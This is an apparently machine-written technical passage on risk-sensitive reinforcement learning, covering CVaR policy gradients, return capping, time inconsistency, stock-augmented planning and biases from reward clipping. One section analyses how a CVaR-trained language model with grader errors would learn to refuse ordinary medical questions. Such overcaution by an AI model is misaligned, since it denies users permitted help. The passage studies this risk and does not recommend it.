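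CVaR = max over y of { y − (1/α) E[max(y − R, 0)] }

The best y is the α-quantile of the return, which is 12 for Hidden Loss at 5%. The average shortfall below 12 is 0.01 × 112 = 1.12, so the score is 12 − 20 × 1.12 = −10.4, the same as before. With y fixed at the quantile, the policy affects only the shortfall. Episodes above the quantile have no shortfall, so they contribute nothing to the gradient.

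Suppose the five lowest returns in a batch of 100 episodes are −100, 4, 6, 7 and 8. Their weights are −108, −4, −2, −1 and 0. The other 95 episodes contribute nothing, so the episode that returned −100 supplies 94% of the total weight.

### Noisy updates and blindness to success

An agent that learns from five episodes in every hundred needs 2,000 episodes to get as many useful examples as ordinary training gets from 100. The updates are also erratic. With Hidden Loss, 37% of batches of 100 contain no disaster, so every return is 12, every weight is zero and the policy doesn't change. Some batches contain two or three disasters and change it a lot.

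More data would reduce that noise, but it wouldn't solve a second problem, which arises when disasters happen in more than 5% of episodes. Suppose the rate is 10%. A typical batch then has about ten disasters, so the 5% quantile is −100 and every weight is zero again. If the agent cut its disaster rate to 6%, the worst 5% of episodes would still all be disasters, so the objective is flat here and doesn't reward the improvement.

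Greenberg and colleagues (2022) named a related problem "blindness to success". *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) explains that a high return may come from luck or from better actions, and that early in training many high returns come from better actions. The CVaR gradient discards high returns whatever their cause. An agent may find its way out of a maze by chance several times and learn nothing from it, because its worst episodes still consist of aimless wandering.

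Mead and colleagues saw the result in a betting game. The agent starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning the amount staked. Betting everything each time maximises the average but loses all the tokens in 74% of games. An agent trained with the plain CVaR gradient at the 20% level learned to bet almost nothing and scored near zero. Staking an eighth of the tokens every round would have scored about 1.2 tokens.

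### Learning from every episode

Greenberg and colleagues proposed starting training with a risk-neutral objective and gradually lowering the CVaR level to its target. Mead and colleagues warn that the agent may get stuck on the risk-neutral policy if the cautious policy is very different from it.

Their own remedy, return capping, keeps every episode but replaces any return above a cap C with C. The agent maximises the average capped return. It gains nothing by exceeding the cap, but a success still scores more than a failure, so it can learn from both. With a fixed cap, cutting the disaster rate from 10% to 6% also raises the average capped return.

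Mead and colleagues prove that maximizing the average capped return gives the policy with the highest CVaR if the cap C equals that policy's α-quantile. The worst fraction α of episodes can contribute at most α times the highest achievable CVaR to the average, and the remaining episodes can contribute at most (1 − α)C. The best CVaR policy reaches both limits, so any policy that matches its capped average must have the same CVaR.

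Nobody knows the right cap in advance, so the program estimates it from the current policy's returns. This can go wrong in the cliff example. At p = 1% the right cap is 8, which gives the short path a score of 6.92 and the long path 8. But if the robot already uses the short path, the 5% quantile of its returns is 10. A cap of 10 changes no returns, so the short path scores 8.9 and the long path 8, and the robot keeps taking the short path. Starting the cap at 5 avoids this, because the short path then scores 3.95 and the long path 5.

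In one test by Mead and colleagues, an agent had to reach a goal worth 16 in a maze and lost 1 for each step. A guard blocked the short route in 20% of episodes and imposed an average penalty of 32. They trained each method six times at the 5% level. One method applied PPO to only the worst episodes.

| Method | Learned the safe route | Learned the guarded route | Never learned to reach the goal |
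|---|---|---|---|
| Return capping | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO on the worst episodes | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Plain CVaR gradient | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The result depended heavily on the minimum cap. In the mazes, a low minimum worked, but the theoretically correct value led agents to the guarded route. In a simulated moon landing, the low minimum was unreliable, and the researchers used a value taken from a trained risk-neutral agent, which required 400,000 extra steps of experience.

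Luo and Delage use the discarded episodes differently. CVaR is the average of the quantiles in the tail, and a program can learn quantiles one step at a time, from all its data, if it tracks which quantile level applies at each step. They add a signal based on these quantiles to the CVaR gradient and can phase it out later. They tested the method with only 20 episodes per update, so at the 10% level the plain CVaR gradient used just two of them.

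In Luo and Delage's maze, the plain gradient failed and the new method quickly settled on the safe route. Return capping earned high returns but didn't find the safe route in all ten runs. It did worse than Mead and colleagues reported, perhaps because Luo and Delage removed PPO's reuse of earlier data from the methods they compared. In their version of the moon landing, where one side of the ground gave a random bonus averaging zero, only the new method learned to land on the other side almost every time. They have not proved that the quantile part converges from an arbitrary starting point.

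#### Rewards at every step

An older approach gives the agent a target but no feedback until the end of the episode, when it scores the agent's shortfall. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, instead reward each step by how much it reduces the shortfall. With a target of 10 and no discounting, an agent that collects 6 and then 6 more gets rewards of 6 and 4, since the last 2 points exceed the target. The rewards add up to the initial shortfall minus the final one, so the best policy stays the same.

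Return capping gives the same step rewards as Muni and colleagues' method when the cap equals the target, but their agent learns how to act for a set of targets at once. It can then pick the best target for any CVaR level without retraining. In a grid where each crater reduced the return by 10, the agent entered fewer craters as the CVaR level fell, and it switched to a longer, safer route at a level between 50% and 60%. The experiments used a small grid and a table of values instead of a neural network.

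Kim and Min (2026), in *Predictive CVaR Q-Learning*, learn for each action the chance that the episode will end in the tail and the return that such episodes contribute. They also vary the target at random during training so that the agent sometimes takes risks and experiences successful outcomes. The table shows CVaR at the 10% level.

| Task | Risk-neutral agent | Kim and Min's agent | Best possible |
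|---|---|---|---|
| Three-step decision tree | 1.96 | 2.45 | 2.50 |
| Grid with obstacles | −58.37 | −55.84 | −53.34 |

The method closed about 90% of the gap in the tree and half of it in the grid. But in the grid it worked only when the agent started with values learned from a risk-neutral policy. Otherwise the agent settled on a poor route, even with the random targets. Kim and Min attribute this failure to blindness to success.

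#### Searching ahead

Tree search chooses an action by simulating many possible futures. A standard planner stores only the average result of each action, which hides rare disasters. Trinh and colleagues store a distribution for each action, either as a histogram or a set of sampled values, and rank actions by lower-tail CVaR plus a bonus for actions the search has rarely tried. The table gives the average number of catastrophes in 200 test runs.

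| Task | Standard planner | Histogram planner | Sample planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff shortcut | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Treasure or safe reward | 119.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Road network | 2.8 | 3.4 | 0 |
| Betting game | 21.1 | 2.0 | 8.5 |
| Guarded maze | 61.7 | 1.3 | 0 |

The gains are large on most tasks but not all. On the road network, the histogram planner had slightly more catastrophes than the standard one. In the betting game, the two CVaR planners lost an average of 5.6 and 13.7 tokens in their worst quarter of games, although an agent that never bet would have lost nothing. This may be because these planners reapply CVaR at each step, while the test measured it over whole games.

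All these results come from small simulated tasks that researchers designed so that caution and average return would conflict. They show that the newer methods can learn caution where the plain gradient fails, but they are weak evidence about large systems with many kinds of failure.

### Learning quantiles and acting on the low ones

An agent can also learn the return distribution first and become cautious only when it picks an action. The network learns quantiles using a penalty that weights overestimates and underestimates differently. For the 5% quantile, the penalty for an overestimate is 19 times that for an underestimate of the same size, so the estimate settles where about 5% of returns fall below it. To choose actions cautiously, the agent averages only the low quantiles.

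In 2018, Dabney and colleagues tried this on Atari games with implicit quantile networks, which take a quantile level as an input and estimate the return at that level. The designer can make the agent cautious by feeding in more low levels, without changing the network. Risk-averse versions scored higher than the risk-neutral one on two games, Asterix and Assault, but the researchers did not settle why. One possible reason is that avoiding death gives the agent more time to collect points, in which case caution would also raise the average score.

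According to Muni and colleagues, Lim and Malik proved in 2022 that agents that take this shortcut may optimise neither the CVaR of the whole episode nor the nested version, because acting on low quantiles at every step is a different problem. Lim and Malik suggested a correction, but Mead and colleagues report that it did poorly against policy-gradient methods in a 2024 comparison. The Atari scores are therefore weak evidence of how well such agents control the risk of a whole episode.

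### Language models and human feedback

The same gradient could train a language model. Each response is an episode, and the return is a score from a grader, such as a model that gives more harmful text a lower score. With 100 responses at the 5% level, training would discourage the five with the lowest scores.

The result depends on how the designer groups the responses. If a batch mixes many prompts, most of the worst responses will probably come from a few hostile prompts, and training will concentrate on those. But some prompts may get low scores whatever the model writes, and they can fill the tail without improving the model. Comparing many responses to the same prompt avoids this, but it requires far more samples, including some for prompts where even the worst response is harmless.

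Grading errors also affect CVaR more than the average score. Suppose an answer scores 1 if it is acceptable and 0 if it is harmful, and the chance of harm is p. The average score is 1 − p, and the CVaR at level α is 1 − p/α when p is below α. At the 5% level, misjudging p by one percentage point changes the average by 0.01 and the CVaR by 0.2.

In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Ni and Lai (2026) study this problem with human comparisons as feedback. After each episode, a person says whether the result was better than a fixed reference, and an adversary may reverse up to C of the answers. The agent learns a reward function from the answers and plans to optimize CVaR. Errors concentrated in the worst episodes can count up to 1/α times as much as under an average objective, and the term for reversed answers in their performance bound grows in proportion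 to C/α.

Their method gives less weight to comparisons where the current reward estimate is very uncertain, because a false answer does the most damage there. In a two-step artificial task with 6,000 episodes and 20 reversed answers, its shortfall from the best policy's return was about half that of a version that weighted all comparisons equally. A method that ignored the possibility of tampering sometimes had an even smaller shortfall, but its confidence ranges became unreliable as more answers were reversed. The theory assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the experiments did not involve a language model.

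### A tail objective or a limit on harm

A designer can instead maximise the average return subject to a limit on the probability of harm. The two approaches can produce agents that accept different risks.

If disasters are allowed in at most 1% of episodes, Hidden Loss barely meets the limit, and the agent chooses it because it has the highest average return. A CVaR agent at the 5% level would reject it.

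The CVaR agent would still accept Hidden Loss's 1% chance of disaster if the usual return were high enough. If that return rose from 12 to x, the score of Hidden Loss at the 5% level would be 0.8x − 20, which beats Steady once x exceeds 37.5. An agent that must keep the chance of disaster below 0.5% would reject Hidden Loss however high its usual return. A limit therefore suits harms that the designer won't accept in exchange for better performance, although it doesn't account for how large those harms are.

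A program can enforce a limit by applying a penalty to each harmful episode and raising it until the measured rate is low enough. For Hidden Loss, any penalty above 88 makes Steady the better choice. Measuring the rate takes many episodes. About 3,000 harmless episodes in a row are needed to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. There may also be no policy that meets the limit. The limit then can't be used to choose the best available policy, but CVaR still ranks them.

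The approaches can be combined. Trinh and colleagues describe a 2025 planner by Zhang and colleagues that maximises average reward while keeping the CVaR of a separate cost below a limit. Because the cost is separate, high reward can't offset harm, and using CVaR takes the size of the harm into account.

The designer of a system that runs indefinitely also has to decide what counts as one outcome. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) minimises the CVaR of the cost in a single operating period, with energy storage as one example. The paper points out that this measure doesn't distinguish isolated bad periods from clusters. An operator who could survive one very bad hour but not ten in a row would need a different objective.

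### The costs of caution

The most obvious drawback is lower average return. In Trinh and colleagues' treasure task, an agent can take a certain reward of 2 or try for a treasure, which gives a reward of 500 with probability 0.4 and otherwise loses 10. Trying for the treasure averages 194, but the CVaR planners took the 2. A larger treasure would make no difference, because CVaR at the 25% level they used averages only the worst quarter of attempts, all of which would still fail. A company that made many such attempts and pooled the results would do far better by trying for the treasure.

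Caution can also lead an agent to refuse to act, as it did in the betting game, and a language model could learn to do the same. Suppose a refusal always scores 0.3, and an answer scores 1 if it is acceptable and 0 if it is harmful. A model trained for the average score should refuse only when the chance of harm exceeds 70%, while one trained for CVaR at the 5% level should refuse once that chance exceeds 3.5%. The lower threshold may be right for questions about explosives, but if a grader wrongly marks 4% of answers to ordinary medical questions as harmful, the model would learn to refuse those questions.

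A tail objective also does not protect against losses that never appear in training. If a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance per episode, 100,000 training episodes have about a 90% chance of not including it. The agent then has no reason to avoid it at any CVaR level. Even an agent that knew the exact odds might accept the risk, because CVaR at the 5% level multiplies the weight of a rare loss by only 20. A one-in-a-million chance of losing 10,000 would lower the CVaR by 0.2.

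Greenberg and colleagues' sampling method addresses part of this problem by running more training episodes under dangerous conditions. Luo and Delage note that the method requires at least partial control over the environment's randomness. A designer can make a simulated road icy more often, but can't do the same for a hazard that the simulator leaves out.

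## Why choices can depend on past luck and plans can change

An agent that maximises its average return can ignore the rewards it has already collected, because they add the same amount to every option still open and so can't change which has the highest average. Most risk-sensitive objectives lack this property, so the best choice may depend on how lucky the agent has been so far. Some objectives also lead an agent to abandon a plan partway through an episode, even though it was the best plan at the start.

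### A plan that the agent later rejects

Suppose an episode has two steps. First, a fair coin pays 0 or 20. The agent sees the result, then chooses between a sure 5 and a second coin flip that pays 0 or 12. Its objective is lower-tail CVaR at the 50% level, the average of the worst half of outcomes. It has four possible plans:

| After a 0 | After a 20 | Possible returns | Average of the worst half | Mean |
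|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 5 | Sure 5 | 5 or 25 | 5 | 15 |
| Sure 5 | Gamble | 5 (half the time), 20 or 32 | 5 | 15.5 |
| Gamble | Sure 5 | 0, 12 or 25 (half the time) | 6 | 15.5 |
| Gamble | Gamble | 0, 12, 20 or 32 | 6 | 16 |

Every episode that starts with a 0 ends below every episode that starts with a 20, so the worst half is exactly the episodes that start with a 0. Within that half the agent takes a plain average, and the gamble averages 6. So the best plan is to gamble after a 0.

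Now the coin lands on 0. If the agent applies the same rule afresh, it compares the worst half of the gamble, which pays 0, with the worst half of the sure payment, which pays 5. It therefore takes the 5, departing from its original plan even though that plan already allowed for the coin landing on 0.

After a 20, the second choice has no effect on the original score, because all those episodes fall in the better half. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, shows that several policies can share the best possible CVaR, and gives an algorithm that picks the one with the highest average return. In this example, that policy also gambles after a 20.

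Researchers call this kind of reversal time inconsistency. Coache and Jaimungal (2022) give a formal test in *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures*. If two plans pay the same up to some later moment, and from then on the first is at least as good as the second whatever has happened, a time-consistent objective must rank the first at least as high from the start. CVaR fails this test because always taking the sure 5 scores higher than always gambling after a 0 (5 against 0) and after a 20 (25 against 20), but lower at the start (5 against 6).

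Keeping to the plan is worth 6 and abandoning it is worth 5. An agent that foresaw its own change of mind would therefore give up any amount below 1 for a device that forced it to keep to the plan and gamble.

### Static and nested objectives

A static objective scores the whole episode's return once, from the start. A nested objective applies the risk measure again at every step, working backwards. In the example, a nested agent first scores the second choice, which is worth 5 after a 0 and 25 in total after a 20. It then treats those scores as sure payments and takes the worst half, which is 5. Always gambling scores 0 after a 0 and 20 after a 20, so its overall score is 0. The nested agent therefore plans to take the sure 5 and has no reason to change that plan later.

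Nesting makes the objective time-consistent, so the best action depends only on the current situation. A program can find that action one step at a time, as it can when the objective is the average return. But the caution compounds from step to step. In Rigter's illustration, two random steps lead to four equally likely costs, the worst of which are 4 and 2. Static CVaR at 50% averages those two to give 3. The nested version takes the worse half at the first step and again at the second, which leaves only the cost of 4.

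The gap widens quickly with more steps. Ten fair coin flips that each pay 0 or 2 have an average total of 10, and the worst half of totals averages about 7.5. Nested CVaR at the same level values each flip at 0, so it values all ten together at 0, and the agent would trade them for a guaranteed penny. In effect, the agent plans for the worst of the 1,024 possible sequences.

A designer can soften this by raising the level used at each step. For ten flips, a nested level of about 80% gives the same score as a static level of 50%. For 100 flips, the matching level is about 93%. The right setting therefore depends on the length of the task, which is one reason nested scores are hard to interpret.

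A static objective suits an owner who is affected only by the final total and can hold the agent to its plan. A nested objective makes more sense if each interim position matters in itself, as it does for a fund whose investors can withdraw every month.

### Why the average and exponential utility escape

With exponential utility, the past factors out:

exp(λ(past + future)) = exp(λ · past) × exp(λ · future)

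When the agent reaches its second choice, the first factor is a fixed positive number that multiplies every option's score, so it can't change how the options rank. At λ = −0.1 the gamble between 0 and 12 has a certainty equivalent of 4.3, so the agent takes the sure 5 after either result. At λ = −0.05 the certainty equivalent is 5.1, so it gambles after either result. In both cases the later choice matches the plan made at the start.

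This gives exponential utility its own Bellman equation. Marthe and colleagues trace it to Howard and Matheson's work of 1972. Without discounting, it is

Q(s, a) = U(r) + (1/λ) ln Σ p(s′) exp(λ max Q(s′, a′))

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s, U(r) is the certainty equivalent of the next reward, p(s′) is the probability of each next situation s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The ordinary Bellman equation uses a plain average instead of the logarithm and exponential. In the coin example at λ = −0.1, the second step is worth 5 and the first flip has a certainty equivalent of 5.66, so the episode is worth 10.66. Calculating the certainty equivalent directly from the returns of 5 and 25 also gives 10.66.

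A program cannot optimise other objectives exactly by working backwards, for one of two reasons. Marthe and colleagues turn each reason into a condition that any objective must meet to be optimised this way.

Under the independence axiom, mixing two gambles with the same third one must not reverse the preference between them. The Allais choices violate this axiom, and so does ranking gambles by CVaR. Compared directly, the sure 5 ranks higher, with a CVaR of 5 against 0 for the gamble. Viewed from the start of the episode, each option is mixed half and half with a sure 25, and the gamble ranks higher, with a CVaR of 6 against 5.

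The translation condition requires that adding the same sure amount to two gambles never reverses a preference between them. CVaR meets it, but most utility functions don't. Suppose an agent's utility is the square root of its total return, and a first coin flip pays it 0 or 20. It then chooses between a sure 5 and a second fair flip that pays 12 or 0. After a 0 it prefers the sure 5, with an expected utility of 2.24 against 1.73, but after a 20 it prefers the flip, by 5.06 to 5.00. The agent is consistent, because it would have planned the same choices at the start. But it must know what the first flip paid, because otherwise it would have to act the same way in both cases and would get one of them wrong.

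Dependence on past luck and a tendency to change plans are therefore separate problems. An agent can have the first without the second.

Only exponential utilities and the plain average meet both conditions, which gives the earlier theorem for episodes of fixed length without discounting. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's result, independence and continuity together imply that the objective is an expected utility. Translation requires that adding a constant to every return doesn't change the agent's preferences. This is possible only if the shifted utility function is a rescaled copy of the original, and the only continuous increasing functions with this property are straight lines and exponentials.

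The theorem covers objectives that change smoothly as the returns change. Quantiles don't change smoothly, but they fail the independence condition anyway. The theorem also applies to agents that learn the full return distribution. Such an agent can evaluate a fixed policy by CVaR or almost any other objective, at least approximately. But even with perfect distributions, it can't optimise any more of these objectives exactly by working backwards than an ordinary agent can.

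#### Discounting brings the problem back

With a discount factor γ, the return is the past rewards plus γᵗ times the return from step t onwards. The second factor becomes exp(λγᵗ · future), so at step t the agent acts as though its coefficient were λγᵗ. Its attitude to risk fades towards neutrality. (Marthe and colleagues print the exponent as negative, which would make the attitude strengthen over time. This looks like a slip.)

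Suppose an agent with λ = −0.1 and γ = 0.9 chooses between a sure 5 and the gamble at every step. It takes the sure 5 for the first six steps and gambles from the seventh onwards. It has to keep track of the step number to follow this policy. If it restarted the calculation at each step with the original coefficient, it would take the sure 5 every time, and its behaviour would again differ from its plan.

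*Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues, 2026) avoids dependence on time by using a nested objective, a recursion that Porteus proposed in 1975. At every step, it takes an exponential certainty equivalent with the same coefficient and discounts the result. In the paper's example, an agent can stay safe and earn 0, or earn 1 per step with a 1% chance each time of falling into a state that gives −10 per step forever. At γ = 0.9, a risk-neutral agent takes the risk. The recursion values the risky action at −47.6 and the safe one at 0 at every time step, so an agent using it always stays safe. An agent that applied exponential utility directly to the discounted return would also start out safe, but after roughly 40 steps its coefficient would be small enough that it would choose the risky action.

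Thoppe and colleagues prove that two learning algorithms converge to the solution of this recursion. They also treat the recursion as equivalent to the exponential utility of the whole discounted return, but the two are equivalent only when nothing after the next step is random.

### Letting the agent see what it has collected

Agents with other objectives can still plan one step at a time if they also observe the stock, a running record of the reward so far. Bäuerle and Ott introduced the stock in 2011 to optimise CVaR.

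The method uses the same rewriting of CVaR as the policy gradient in the previous section, with b in place of y:

CVaR = max over b of { b + (1/α) E[min(R − b, 0)] }

With b fixed, the policy affects only the average shortfall below b. This average is an expected utility, so it satisfies independence. It fails only the translation condition, and the stock fixes that.

In the coin example, b = 12 is a correct choice. The agent starts with a stock of −12 and tries to maximize the average of min(final stock, 0). After a 0, its stock is still −12. The sure payment would raise it to −7, while the gamble would leave it at −12 or 0, an average of −6, so the agent gambles. After a 20, its stock is 8 and it can't fall short. The average shortfall over the whole episode is 3, and the formula gives 12 − 3/0.5 = 6, the best possible CVaR.

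The agent now carries out its original plan without a commitment device, because b stays fixed and only the stock changes. Before, it abandoned the plan because it chose b again after a 0. The new calculation set b to 5, which made the sure payment look best.

To find the right b, a program solves the problem for many starting stocks and picks the one that gives the formula its highest value. With discounting, the new stock after each step is the sum of the old stock and the reward, divided by γ. At γ = 0.9, a first reward of 9 contributes 10 to the new stock, because a reward of 10 on the next step would add the same amount to the return.

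#### Which objectives this repairs

*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* works out how far the method extends. Its algorithms keep a return distribution for each combination of situation and stock. At each step they choose the action with the best score for the stock plus the future return, then pass the resulting distribution back to the step before. For episodes of limited length this always succeeds if the objective meets two conditions, and can fail if it doesn't:

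- If one policy scores at least as well as another from every starting point, it must also do so when chance picks the starting point.
- Multiplying every return by γ must never reverse a ranking.

The translation condition no longer applies. Without discounting, every expected utility qualifies, including the square root. With discounting, the average shortfall and the average distance from a target still qualify, but exponential utility does not, because shrinking the returns changes which choices it favors. An agent using exponential utility must keep track of time, but if it does, it doesn't need the stock.

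CVaR fails the first condition, so even an agent that sees its stock can't optimise CVaR by choosing the action with the best CVaR at each step. It can optimise CVaR by using a fixed b.

Endless discounted tasks are harder, and the paper proves success on them only for objectives whose score can't jump when returns change slightly. In its example of what can go wrong with other objectives, the agent's goal is a return above zero, and it can either collect a reward of 1 and stop, or wait. Waiting one more step is harmless because the discounted reward is still positive, so a program that works one step at a time may treat waiting as being as good as collecting, and keep waiting forever without ever getting the reward.

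For episodes of limited length, the method also works for some objectives that are not expected utilities. One example is an objective that equals 1 if the return is certain not to be negative and 0 otherwise.

#### Experiments with a visible stock

The same researchers built an agent called DηN (pronounced "din"), which adds the stock to the inputs of a standard network that learns quantiles. They first trained it to finish as close as possible to a target return. In a small grid with a reward of 2 in one corner and −1 in another, one trained agent could reach very different targets when its starting stock was changed, averaging 6.95 for a target of 7 and −7.87 for a target of −8. In another grid, with γ = 0.5, the agent reached targets of 0.5 or 0.25 by delaying a reward until discounting had reduced it to the right size.

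They then tried the Atari game Pong, where a low request means letting the opponent score:

| Requested return | Average return | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.26 | 1.74 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 0.15 |
| 0 | −0.23 | 0.29 |
| −2 | −2.06 | 0.18 |
| −4 | −3.97 | 0.14 |

The researchers suspect that the agent missed the request for 4 because its training data contained too little that was useful for such high scores. The other results depended on reusing recorded moves, and without this the agent did not achieve comparable ones. The game itself doesn't react to the stock, so a program can replace the stock in a recorded move with any other value and use the move again as training data. The researchers also cut episodes from 30 minutes to 25 seconds, because with γ at 0.997 a point scored after 25 seconds changes the discounted return by only about 0.32.

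For CVaR, the grid had a safe exit worth 1 and a riskier exit worth 3, surrounded by cells that subtracted 2 from the return half the time. The agent used the safe exit at low CVaR levels and the riskier exit more often as the level rose, with no retraining between levels. This was a mild test of caution, since even an unlucky trip to the riskier exit returned about 1 in total. The agent sometimes collected nothing. The researchers attribute this to errors in the learned distributions, which led the agent to set b too low. Every action then appeared to meet the target, so the agent chose at random.

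An agent trained for upper-tail CVaR showed a similar indifference. The riskiest route gave a reward of either 1.5 or nothing at each of three cells, so an agent that stuck to it would end with nothing 12.5% of the time. At the 1% level, the trained agent ended with nothing only about 3% of the time. After one failure, its target was out of reach, so all actions scored the same. It then chose at random, rather than cautiously, and often landed on cells with a guaranteed reward.

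These experiments show that one network can learn to act well over a range of stocks in simple settings. They also suggest that the method needs accurate distribution estimates, because small errors in them can produce aimless behaviour.

### Two shortcuts that fail

The simplest alternative to a stock is to learn the distribution of future returns and always take the action with the best CVaR. Such an agent may optimise neither the static objective nor the nested one. In the coin game above, it takes the sure 5 after a 0, so it misses the best static score. If it is offered a sure cost of 3.5 in place of Rigter's two random steps, it accepts the random steps because it computes their CVaR cost as 3, whereas a nested agent computes 4 and refuses them. Marthe and colleagues note that agents of this type sometimes earn better average returns in practice, which may be a good reason to use them,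 but not for controlling CVaR.

The second shortcut, which Chow and colleagues proposed in 2015, looked much sounder. The agent tracks a risk level between 0 and 1 instead of a stock, which can take any value and so makes the planning problem considerably larger. In the coin game, the level starts at 50%. After a 0 it rises to 100%, because all the episodes on that branch belong to the worst half. An agent at 100% maximises the average, so it correctly gambles.

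The program sets the levels as an adversary would, dividing the worst half among the possible next situations to make the score as low as possible. This calculation gives the right CVaR for a policy fixed in advance. Chow and colleagues also used it to search for the best policy, letting the agent pick its best action separately for each level the adversary might assign.

*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example where the search goes wrong. Two situations are equally likely. In one, the agent receives 10. In the other, it chooses between a sure 0 and a gamble that loses 50 with probability 0.4 and wins 100 with probability 0.6. At the 50% level, choosing the sure 0 gives a CVaR of 0, and choosing the gamble gives −14. The best possible CVaR is therefore 0, but the method returns 4.

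The error comes from the order of the moves. The agent actually acts first, and which outcomes make up its worst half depends on what it chose. The method instead makes the adversary divide its weight once, before the agent acts. The adversary should put all its weight on the situation with the choice if the agent takes the sure 0, but only 40% if the agent takes the gamble. Its best compromise is 60%, at which both actions score 4.

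A finer grid of risk levels doesn't remove the error. Hau and colleagues list several published papers that claimed or assumed the method was optimal, and one application to motion planning for automated vehicles. Methods that track the reward accumulated so far are unaffected. A similar decomposition works for quantiles. A quantile is the best score over possible divisions instead of the worst, so no adversary has to move second.

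Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, explain why the method fails. In Hau and colleagues' example, the method's policy takes the sure 0 when its level is 50%. The worst half of outcomes then lies entirely in that situation, so the level there should have been 100%. But at 100% the policy would have gambled. No assignment of levels is consistent with both the policy and its worst outcomes. Godbout and Durand prove that the resulting errors always overstate a policy's CVaR, which makes the policy look safer than it is.

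They also show that better algorithms can't fully fix the approach. In a version of the example with a third action, agents that start at levels of 25%, 50% and 75% all reach the same situation with a level of 50%, yet each needs a different action. No single policy that depends only on the situation and the level can be best for all three, so Godbout and Durand advise training a separate policy for each risk level of interest. Using a stock avoids this conflict because the best action for a given situation and stock is the same whatever level the agent started from. This is why a single DηN agent could work for many levels.

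### Playing to a target score

Some objectives reward the agent only for reaching a target. The agent then uses the stock to track how many points it still needs, and it can switch from extreme caution to extreme recklessness within one episode.

Suppose the agent has two choices left, each between a sure 5 and the gamble on 0 or 12, and wants the highest probability of reaching its target:

| Points still needed | Best play | Chance of success |
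|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Take the sure 5 as long as it is needed | 100% |
| 11 or 12 | Gamble, and gamble again after a loss | 75% |
| 13 to 17 | Gamble once and take the sure 5 once | 50% |
| 18 to 24 | Gamble twice | 25% |
| 25 or more | Anything | 0% |

A risk-neutral agent would gamble every time, since 6 is more than 5. The target-seeking agent gives up average return when it is close to its target and gambles when it is far behind. An observer who saw only one kind of episode would conclude that the agent was risk-averse or that it wasn't, depending on the kind, even though its objective never changed.

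Larger stakes make the agent's shifts between caution and risk-taking more extreme. On the last step, an agent that is 3 points above its target would rather do nothing than take a bet that wins 1,000 with probability 0.99 and otherwise loses 4. The bet is worth about 990 on average, but it adds a 1% chance of finishing below the target. An agent that is 12 points short would accept a bet that wins 12 with probability 0.01 and otherwise loses 1,000. It will miss the target if it does nothing, and missing by 1,012 scores no worse than missing by 12.

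The CVaR agent with a fixed b avoids the second kind of behaviour because it counts the size of the shortfall, so it would refuse the bet that risks 1,000. Far below its target, it acts as a risk-neutral agent because every point gained reduces the shortfall equally. It is more cautious near the target. If it needs 8 points and has one choice left, the sure 5 leaves it 3 short, while the gamble leaves it 4 short on average, so it takes the 5. An agent that counted only success or failure would gamble, because the sure 5 would not reach the target.

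## Risk attitudes that training produces unintentionally

Some designers choose a risk attitude on purpose. Jiang and colleagues gave language models a risk-seeking objective, and *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) describes training them to be cautious. But agents can become risk-averse or risk-seeking even when their designers only want a high average return. The cause may be how a program scales rewards, updates its estimates or gathers data.

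### Clipped rewards and lopsided updates

Small changes to training can alter the values that an agent learns for the three example policies:

| Training rule | Steady | Long Shot | Hidden Loss | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 10 | 8.01 | 10.88 | Hidden Loss |
| Rewards clipped to between −1 and 1 | 1 | −0.98 | 0.98 | Steady |
| Bad surprises count double | 10 | 3.53 | 9.78 | Steady |
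| Good surprises count double | 10 | 16.8 | 11.4 | Long Shot |
| Surprises clipped to between −1 and 1 | 10 | −0.99 | 11.99 | Hidden Loss |

Reward clipping replaces any reward above 1 with 1 and any reward below −1 with −1. DQN used it on Atari games so that the same settings would work for every game, even though scores differ greatly in size between games. If each example policy gives its return as a single reward, clipping turns 10, 12 and 900 all into 1. Hidden Loss then averages 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, and the agent switches to Steady.

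The agent looks cautious here, but it would make the same choice whether the disaster's reward were −2 or −1,000,000,000, because clipping turns both into −1. With large losses, clipping can even make the agent reckless. It would choose a coin flip between 0 and −1,000 over a sure loss of 2, because after clipping the flip averages −0.5 and the sure loss becomes −1. With gains, it would choose a sure 2 over a 90% chance of 1,000, because after clipping the sure gain becomes 1 and the gamble averages 0.9.

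The effect also depends on whether the reward comes all at once or in small amounts. If Long Shot gave its prize as 900 separate rewards of 1, clipping would not change the prize.

An agent that learns from experience usually keeps an estimate V of its return and, after each return R, moves V a small step towards R. The difference R − V is the surprise. Shen and colleagues describe a rule that Mihatsch and Neuneier proposed in 2002, which makes the learning rates unequal by multiplying good surprises by 1 − κ and bad ones by 1 + κ. At κ = 1/3 the multipliers are 2/3 and 4/3, so a bad surprise moves V twice as far as a good one of the same size.

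The estimate settles where the upward and downward steps balance. For Hidden Loss that means

0.99 × (12 − V) = 2 × 0.01 × (V + 100)

which gives V = 9.78, just below Steady. The agent values the policy as though the disaster had a probability of 1.98% instead of 1%. For Long Shot, it acts as though the chance of winning were about 0.5%.

Mihatsch and Neuneier intended this effect, but a designer could also cause it by accident, for example by shrinking the updates that follow bad results to keep training stable. Good surprises would then count for more than bad ones, and if they counted twice as much, the agent would choose Long Shot.

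In longer episodes the bias acts at every step, as in a nested objective. If bad surprises count twice as much as good ones, the agent values a fair coin flip with a reward of 0 or 2 at 0.67, and ten such flips at 6.7. Applying the same rule once to the total of the ten flips would give 9.1.

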